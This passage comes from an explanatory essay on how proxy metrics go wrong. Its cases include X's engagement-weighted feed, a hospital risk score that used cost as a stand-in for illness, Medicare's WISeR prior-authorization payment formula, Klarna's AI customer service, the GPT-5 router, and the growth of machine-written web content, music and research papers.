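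Users in the study liked and reposted far more often than they replied, and their likes and reposts went to content that agreed with their values. The data therefore don't support the statement in Stanford HAI's account of the study that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. If the explanation is right, the problem was the weight the ranking gave to replies, which were rare.

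The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers recorded 961 interactions by 149 participants whose posts had value labels, and only about 65 of those interactions (6.8%) were replies. The study is also observational, so it can't show that replying caused the mismatch, and Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test this. They also found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Democrats may therefore have seen more posts to argue with, and a ranker that favoured popular posts would have suited them less well even if they had never replied.

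X did not comment for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that it no longer did. According to Bier, the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make people angry, and the company knew that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. He wrote that a month earlier X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

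Bier could see the internal data, and his account supports the proposed mechanism. But he gave no figures for the drop, and the published code differs from his description. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for mutual follows, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen times.

### What people click and what they say they want

A defender of engagement ranking could answer that questionnaires are a poor guide to what people want. Economists usually trust *revealed preferences*, which they infer from behaviour, over *stated preferences*, which people report, because people may tell researchers what sounds good and their answers may not predict what they do. On this view, people who spend every evening arguing with strangers do so because they want to.

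Milli and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of preference differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. They reported what each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

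The results below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much posts in the chronological feed varied. As a rough guide, researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
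| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Across all posts, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so engagement was some indication of what they wanted. It failed for political posts, where the algorithm chose much angrier posts than the chronological feed showed, and users wanted them less. Who people followed can't explain the difference, because the chronological feed came from the same followed accounts. However, the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and a single snapshot can't show lasting effects.

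The researchers also built a third feed from the ten posts, out of roughly twenty per user, that each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side, and it removed hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards the other side roughly unchanged. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking.

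People who get what they ask for may therefore see less disagreement. If users would welcome polite posts from opponents, the small pool exaggerates this problem, because the algorithm had picked about half of the posts in it for engagement. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced that hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

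Neither kind of preference is simply the true one. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If that holds on real platforms, a company that ranks by clicks may lose customers over a longer period than its usual tests cover.

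### Effects on political opinions

A feed with angrier posts does not necessarily change what users believe. In the best-known test, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones around the 2020 US election and measured the effects for up to three months. They found no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, or how much people dislike the other political side.

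*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on X with a different result. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their opinions became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. As on Meta's platforms, neither switch had a measurable effect on affective polarisation, and neither changed which party people said they supported.

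The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Turning the algorithm off had little effect in Meta's experiment, and it had little effect on X too. The likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A test that only removes the algorithm from people who have used it for years would miss this kind of effect. The experiments also differed in platform and year, so this may not be the whole explanation.

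The result also complicates using a chronological feed as a neutral baseline, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, the chronological feed reflects some of its effects.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole feed, so their result does not isolate the effect of the engagement weights. In 2023, for example, Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, regardless of how likely a reader was to enjoy or answer them. Neither experiment measures what happens when writers adapt. If anger gets attention, people who want attention may write angrier posts, which then appear in everyone's feeds, whether or not those feeds are ranked.

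### Facebook's better-sounding measure

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", with the goal of encouraging conversation between friends and family instead of passive scrolling. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for people's well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. In practice the company gave points to recorded actions. A long comment earned far more points than a like, and interactions between people who were close got extra weight.

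Facebook's researchers later warned of unhealthy effects on news and politics, according to internal documents reported in *The Wall Street Journal* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Publishers and political parties had noticed that outrage drew comments and shares, and some parties told the company they had shifted towards negative messages as a result. Facebook eventually reduced the influence of some of these signals for political and health content.

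The new name described a worthwhile goal, but the system still counted comments and shares, and arguments produce many of both. Much of the failure was adversarial, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because publishers and parties with their own goals learned what the measure rewarded.

X is now trying to deal with the same kind of behaviour, and in November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. By Mick's reading of the December code, if a post has the reply label, its predicted replies should not count towards its ranking. He could not confirm that this rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. Such a rule makes the measure harder to exploit, but it relies on another model to judge which posts push people to reply, and writers can learn to get around that model too.

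### Ranking by something else

Platforms already use some stated preferences. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and include those predictions in the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can help retain users. But few people answer surveys, so survey answers are harder to predict than clicks, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

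A calmer feed may not reduce users' activity, as a company might fear. Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on Twitter, cited by Milli and colleagues, that moved posts hostile to the other political side further down the feed. Users liked and shared posts as much as before. But likes and shares don't measure time on the site or advertising revenue, which matter more to the company.

A more ambitious alternative lets users set the objective themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that people use to weight the values they want in their feed. The system scores each post for the values it expresses, combines those scores with the user's weights and sorts posts by the total. This resembles X's formula, with the user's chosen values in place of predicted reactions. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values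 they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds.

This answers the complaint that the platform alone chooses the weights. It still requires a proxy, because a model has to estimate which values a post expresses, and writers could learn to sound caring just as they have learned to provoke replies. Individual control also doesn't protect other people, since a user may sincerely want a feed that is hostile to another group.

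Epstein, who also worked on these feeds, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers", in which people see only content that agrees with their values, would be "a very scary and dark reality". The extra filtering in Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed suggests that the risk is real, at least for politics. Epstein said many people probably do care about seeing diverse views, though he said he had no data on this. He added that this wish may not be among the 19 values on his questionnaire, in which case a feed that ranked posts by those values would not account for it.

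## Cost: a hospital risk score, Medicare reviews and customer service

Cost is even easier to measure than engagement, because organisations already record what they spend. It can be used as a *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict, when people want to know something else, such as how ill a patient is. Cutting costs can also be the objective itself.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra attention and better-coordinated care to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so the hospitals use commercial software to score each patient's risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used score. Ziad Obermeyer had also worked on the stroke study, in which medical records mostly identified people who used a lot of health care.

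The researchers had records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Among patients with the same risk score, they compared signs of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions and how well blood pressure and diabetes were controlled. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

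The score did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

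To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers kept the number of places fixed and replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label.

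| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but left it far below 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from directly removing the gap in illness at the threshold, while the table shows the results of a model that has a better label but still predicts from imperfect records.

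Even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low, because the difference in spending was real. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that extra information can make such a score worse. Suppose two patients have spent the same amount on care, but one has much better insurance. The well-insured patient will probably spend more next year, but is probably less ill, since the other patient spent just as much despite poorer access. A model that predicts cost will use the insurance information to rank the healthier patient higher. The paper's rule is to leave out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it is associated with the proxy and the real goal in opposite directions.

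The company that made the score repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings concern a single algorithm at one medical centre. The company's data show that the bias was not limited to that centre, but they don't cover other companies' algorithms.

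In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review algorithms that use race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Researchers have also built tools to detect bad labels early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested one on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this sample was enough to identify which of the three labels in the table above produced the least bias.

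The hospital and the company seem to have misjudged their own goal. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) traces the bias to an earlier choice between reducing spending and widening access to care. The score would have suited a hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients, but the programmes were meant for people with the greatest medical needs, and the company helped to change the label once it saw the results. The patients who missed out on extra care bore most of the harm.

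### Medicare pays firms a share of what they save

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare, doctors usually treat patients without asking permission first, then bill the government. Less than 1% of spending on doctors' services and other outpatient care needed advance approval in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. Regional contractors generally review claims after treatment, and Medicare pays them for the cost of that work.

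In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private firms use AI and clinicians to decide whether requests for 13 groups of services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators, meet Medicare's existing rules. Doctors may skip the request, but the firm then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

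The firms earn a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each refused request as follows:

$$\text{payment} = B \times (1 - d) \times 0.25 \times q$$

- $B$ is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient received the service, leaving out the patient's own share.
- $d$ is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors already rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. It prevents firms from earning money for savings that predate them.
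- $q$ depends on the firm's quality score. It is 1 for a score of at least 85%, 0.95 for a score from 60% to 84%, and 0.9 for anything lower.

For example, if a service costs Medicare $1,000 and had an earlier rejection rate of 10%, a firm with a good quality score would earn $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for refusing it.

| Outcome of the request | Payment to the firm |
|---|---|
| The firm approves it | $0 |
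| The firm refuses it and the refusal stands | $225 |
| The firm refuses it, then approves a resubmission within 120 days | $0 |
| The firm refuses it and the doctor wins an appeal | $0, after any repayment |

CMS wants to avoid unnecessary care, but it pays for refusals that stand. A refusal may stand because the patient didn't need the treatment, or because the doctor didn't have time to try again. Suppose the refusal of a doubtful request has a 60% chance of being reversed. Refusing still earns $90 on average, minus the cost of handling any resubmissions, while approving earns nothing.

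The formula also gives firms little reason to teach doctors to request fewer unnecessary treatments, although CMS requires the firms to educate doctors. If a doctor stops requesting a useless injection, Medicare saves the whole cost and the firm earns nothing.

### The safeguards

A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other protections. Doctors can resubmit a request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The firm gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses, and must pay for every extra review itself. CMS argues that this encourages firms to decide correctly the first time. However, under the participant guide, a request made 120 days or more after the first decision counts as a new one for payment purposes.

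The adjustment for quality is small. A firm that scored below 60% would still receive 90% of the normal payment for each refusal. If carelessness let it double its refusals, and those refusals stood, it would earn 1.8 times as much as a careful firm. CMS's power to withhold payments or expel a firm is a much stronger deterrent, if its audits catch bad decisions.

Appeals give less protection than the table suggests. After a refusal, a doctor who wants to appeal rather than resubmit must first treat the patient, bill Medicare, and wait for it to reject the claim. Many doctors may not want to take that risk for an expensive procedure.

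The pilot also exempts doctors who have made at least 10 requests, if the firm has approved at least 90% of them. Firms can lower the 90% threshold but not raise it, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) gives 80% as the figure for Washington. Lowering it saved Virtix some reviews, but Virtix gave up the chance to earn money by refusing those doctors' requests. A firm interested only in refusals would have been less likely to do this.

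It is unclear how much the AI contributes to refusals. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the firm reviewing requests in Oklahoma, told KGOU (2026) that its AI can't deny care and that a specialised clinician always makes the final decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, answers this kind of argument by saying that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. It also says little is known about the systems the firms use. The payment formula applies to the firm, which could respond by changing its software, its instructions to clinicians or its staffing. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how CMS chose an objective than of how an AI system pursues one.

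### The case for cutting this spending

When CMS invited firms to apply, it cited an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending. The existing system also has a bad incentive, since doctors who charge for each service earn more by providing more services. Unnecessary operations also expose patients to pain and risk. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, notes that advance approval could steer patients away from such treatments, though it could also delay care they need.

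The first study of the pilot suggests that it quickly changed what doctors do. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that researchers compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, from 2024 to June 2026. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than the researchers expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services.

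The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of these services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not significant. This makes it more likely that the reviews caused the drop in the targeted services. The records covered patients with other insurance as well as Medicare patients, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may have been larger.

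The study can't determine whether patients needed the care they missed, which its lead author, Hannah Neprash, calls the key question. The gap was also smaller in the second three months than in the first. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or patients may have received in spring the care that the reviews had delayed in winter, in which case some of the apparent savings were only postponed spending.

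The possible savings also depend on what makes the services expensive. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, expected only a modest impact in the first year. Skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, accounted for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and spending on them grew largely because prices rose. Reviews of individual requests do not change prices, which CMS addressed separately with new national payment rates.

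### Refusals and delays

The available figures on refusals differ greatly between firms. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on the first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. Some difference is expected because CMS chose services for WISeR that it considered prone to waste, while Medicare Advantage plans review a much wider range of services.

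Records that EFF obtained from CMS show that two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, a firm called Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was.

These figures do not include successful appeals, and we can't tell from them how many refusals were correct. In a June 2026 letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data. When Think Global Health asked the firms in Oklahoma and Texas about their refusals, both referred the question to CMS. If independent clinicians reviewed a random sample of refusals, they could estimate how many patients had needed the treatment.

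There is better evidence of delays. CMS expects decisions within three days, but one request in EFF's records waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six firms about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusal. Genzeon, the firm in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in early February. It accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems after a rushed start.

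In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, staff said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The hospitals had also hired extra staff for the paperwork. The survey is limited as evidence because the hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, and because Senator Cantwell's office released it as part of a report against the pilot. But CMS confirmed in its own letters that delays were common.

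Some of the burden falls on patients even when they get the treatment. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval first, so he had to come back about a month later and spent a total of 10 hours on the road for one injection.

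Medicare doesn't pay for Curry's extra trip or the time his clinic spent on forms. Both are like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, although the quality score partly accounts for delay. The firms did not misjudge their own goal, which is to earn what the formula pays. CMS may have misjudged its goal if many of the refused treatments were necessary. Even if all of them were wasteful, CMS made part of its saving by shifting work and waiting onto doctors and patients.

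The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against considering its repeal, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would have cut off its funding. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026. CMS has also considered extending reviews to more urgent services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possibilities. Delays that are just an inconvenience for some patients today could be dangerous for patients who need those services.

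### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. Klarna said the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company expected it to improve profits by $40 million that year.

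Klarna measured more than cost. It said that customers now resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, that they rated the assistant about as highly as human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The assistant was available at any hour in more than 35 languages. For someone who only wants to know when a payment is due, using it is clearly better than waiting for an agent.

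These measures could still miss bad service. Repeat inquiries fall when the assistant solves a problem, but also when a customer gives up. An average satisfaction score can stay steady if simple questions go better and a smaller number of difficult disputes go much worse.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely as customer service agents, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human. He had been an enthusiastic advocate of replacing staff with AI, so he had little reason to invent the problem. However, his statement does not show how many customers had poor service.

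Many people took this as proof that the experiment had failed, but Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company had added people for the cases where they were most useful and left routine questions to the AI.

By Siemiatkowski's account, Klarna misjudged its own goal. A payments company needs customers to trust it with their money, and losing a customer could cost it far more than it saves on a chat. Klarna therefore had a commercial reason to correct the mistake within about a year, but no such reason to make up for the time customers had wasted or the work human agents had lost.

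### The GPT-5 router

AI companies face a similar choice each time someone asks a question. A small, fast model is cheap to run, while a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, costs more and takes longer. A *router* is a program that decides which model should answer. In a simple design, it chooses the model $m$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{Q}(m) - \lambda\, c(m)$$

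where $\hat{Q}(m)$ is the estimated quality of that model's answer, $c(m)$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ is how much the operator cares about cost. The operator knows the cost fairly precisely but has to guess the quality. A question that looks easy and isn't will therefore tend to go to the cheap model.

Suppose the cheap model answers 1,000 questions for $1 and makes 100 mistakes, while the expensive one answers them for $20 and makes 40. The expensive model avoids 60 mistakes for an extra $19, or about 32 cents each. Paying that much to avoid a mistake is well worth it for questions about medicine doses but not for film trivia. The user bears most of the harm from a mistake, so an operator that considers only its own costs will use the cheap model too often.

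OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the question, the tools it required, and whether the user explicitly asked it to think hard. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. It did not say how much weight the router gave to cost.

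Users complained almost immediately. OpenAI had removed older models from the menu, including GPT-4o, which many people liked, and some suspected that OpenAI was using the router to give them cheaper answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the router had been broken for much of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

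The suspicion about cheaper answers does not fit the overall figures well. Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of $20-plan subscribers from 7% to 24%. Some questions surely went to a weaker model than the user would have picked. But most free users had never picked a reasoning model, and the router gave more of them access to one.

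In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing for users of its free and cheapest plans. Their questions then went to the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. *WIRED* reported that the router had been expensive because it sent more people to reasoning models. It also reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the router had reduced the number of daily users. Many people apparently preferred a quick answer to a better but slower one.

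OpenAI therefore seems to have misjudged what its users wanted, first by taking away their choice of model and then by overestimating their patience. The later change lowered its costs and suited people who wanted speed. It was worse for people who couldn't tell their question was difficult, because they were unlikely to switch to the reasoning model themselves.

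## Volume: machine-written articles, videos and research papers

Lower costs let a publisher write as many articles as it likes, whereas a company that answers customers' questions is still limited by how many they ask. Advertisers and platforms usually pay publishers by the view, because they can count views far more easily than they can tell whether a reader learned anything.

### Why cheap items multiply

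Suppose a publisher earns half a cent per view and has $100 to spend on either one good article written by a person or machine-written articles at 10 cents each.

| Plan | Articles | Views per article | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1 | 30,000 | $150 | $50 |
| Written by a machine | 1,000 | 100 | $500 | $400 |

A machine-written article covers its cost with 20 views. The average of 100 views could come from one article in a hundred that gets 10,000 views while the rest get none, so the publisher doesn't need to know in advance which ones will succeed. The publisher also has little reason to improve them, because spending $10 on editing one article would pay off only if it brought in at least 2,000 more views, while the same $10 would buy 100 more articles and earn $50.

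This can't continue forever, because readers have limited time. If readers give a total of $T$ views, each view pays $r$ and each article costs $c$, publishers can keep adding articles until their total income only just covers their costs:

$$N = \frac{rT}{c}$$

A million views bring in $5,000. That covers 50 articles that cost $100 each and get 20,000 views each, or 50,000 articles that cost 10 cents each and get 20 views each. This assumes that views are spread evenly and that readers don't care which kind they get. If readers avoid the cheap articles or ranking systems rank them lower, they average fewer than 20 views and lose money.

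Content farms, which publish large numbers of cheap pages to attract search traffic or advertising money, existed before language models, but they had to pay writers. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, describes machine-written articles as an alternative to spending hundreds of dollars on human-written ones.

### How much of the web is machine-written

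Three recent studies use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but measure different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of all pages, in every language, that contain text a model wrote or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center count of English pages that a model had written or substantially edited. Graphite counted only newly published English articles.

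| Count | Sample | Detector error | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 | Estimated separately for different kinds of page, then corrected | About 24% in August 2026 |
| Chavda | 10,000 random pages from July 2026 | About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT wrongly flagged | 10% |
| Graphite | 55,400 random articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 | Under 2% of human articles flagged; under 2% of machine articles missed, on average | About 50% of new articles in early 2026 |

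Much of the difference between 10% and 50% arises because the archive contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reported that the Pew figure rises above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch.

The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text more common in English than in other languages, so language can't be the reason. The Pew figure is the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, along with a second one for English, but also adjusted for pages the detectors had missed, and they may have counted lighter editing. The correction makes theirs the better estimate of the whole web, though its accuracy depends on how well the test texts represent real pages. Even after correction,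 they estimated that 0.8% to 4.9% of pages, depending on the part of the web, contained AI text in 2019, when the true share was probably close to zero.

Graphite tested its detectors on articles that three models had written from short summaries, but not on drafts that a person had then reworked. Its low error rates may not apply to reworked drafts, which are probably harder to detect.

The trends also seem to conflict. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the share of all pages has sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. If half of new articles are machine-written and most old ones are not, the overall share will keep rising, but that alone doesn't explain why the rise sped up. Models may also be writing more of the pages that Graphite excluded, such as those of shops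 and local businesses.

Machine-written pages can be useful. Most pages belong to little-known sites, and the examples that Visokay and colleagues list include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A roofer who writes badly or has no time to write may use a model to produce an accurate page that would not otherwise exist, and none of these counts would separate that page from slop.

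### Production and attention

AI text can make up a large share of what publishers produce but a small share of what people read. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many links they receive from other well-linked sites. On the sites with the most such links, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on those with the fewest. Someone following links at random would therefore see less AI text than the overall count suggests.

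The gap is larger in search results. An earlier Graphite study estimated that machines wrote about half of all articles, but people wrote 86% of those among top Google results and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing the machine-written share because such articles did badly in search. The formula above predicts this when views per article fall, but Graphite did not measure traffic and can't rule out other reasons.

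Music provides better evidence, because a streaming service can measure both what it receives and what people play. Deezer, a French service, runs an AI-music detector on its catalogue. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, over half of all deliveries on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

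Much of that listening was fake. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had used bots or similar methods to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, human listening to these tracks makes up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The music doesn't need to be good for the fraud to work. Having many tracks probably helps, because a few fake plays on each of a thousand songs are less suspicious than thousands on one. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is adversarial failure, since the seller manipulates the count that determines the payment.

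Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how often it mistakes human-made music for AI-made music. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 tracks a day that aren't AI-made, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mislabel about 900 of them. The company also sells its detector to other firms, so it benefits if they consider the problem serious.

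The low share of streams is also weaker evidence of listeners' taste than it seems, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations. Listeners do come across them elsewhere. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library, though one track may be a tiny part of a library. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such tracks. In an earlier blind test with two AI songs and one human one, 97% of people couldn't tell which were which.

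The evidence on short video is weaker. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 Shorts that YouTube recommended to be AI-generated. One new account can't represent viewers with years of viewing history. The figure also counts recommendations, so it can't be compared directly with Deezer's count of uploads.

### Labels, payments and rankings

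Deezer labels AI-generated albums, leaves the tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fake. It has promised to add a setting by the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated music from a user's search results. In July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer* that the company also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for several months.

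So far these measures have not reduced production. Deezer was already excluding AI tracks from recommendations in 2025, yet daily deliveries rose from 60,000 in January 2026 to 75,000 in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and to nearly 90,000 by October. One reason may be that musicians and fraudsters usually send a track to many services, so a single service's rules hardly affect their total income. The measures may have done more to protect listeners, but that effect can't be measured without figures from a similar service that did nothing.

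In Deezer's survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. LinkedIn lets users report AI content, and more than a million people have done so, according to the Japanese blogger kaztaira (2026). Those reports are evidence that AI content annoys users, but not that they now see less of it.

### Why researchers' papers are counted

Universities and funders often reward scientists for publishing, as they did when researchers published redundant or preliminary results. Committees can count a candidate's papers in minutes, but learning whether the findings hold up may take years. If a language model saves a scientist weeks of writing, the easiest way to benefit is to write more papers.

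The largest study of this effect is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

To detect AI assistance, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the point when the author adopted AI, and compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. They left out core AI fields, where research was growing quickly anyway.

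| Repository | Increase in output after adoption |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 59.8% |

The increase appeared under several detection methods, but the study can't prove that language models caused it. An author who is writing many papers has more chances to trigger the detector, so the date when an author seems to have adopted a model may just fall in a productive period. The detector also misses people who heavily edit a model's text. The data end in mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about newer models, which can do much more of the research itself.

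### Complex writing as a sign of quality

Reviewers have often treated polished, complex writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity with a readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and quality by whether a paper was later published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

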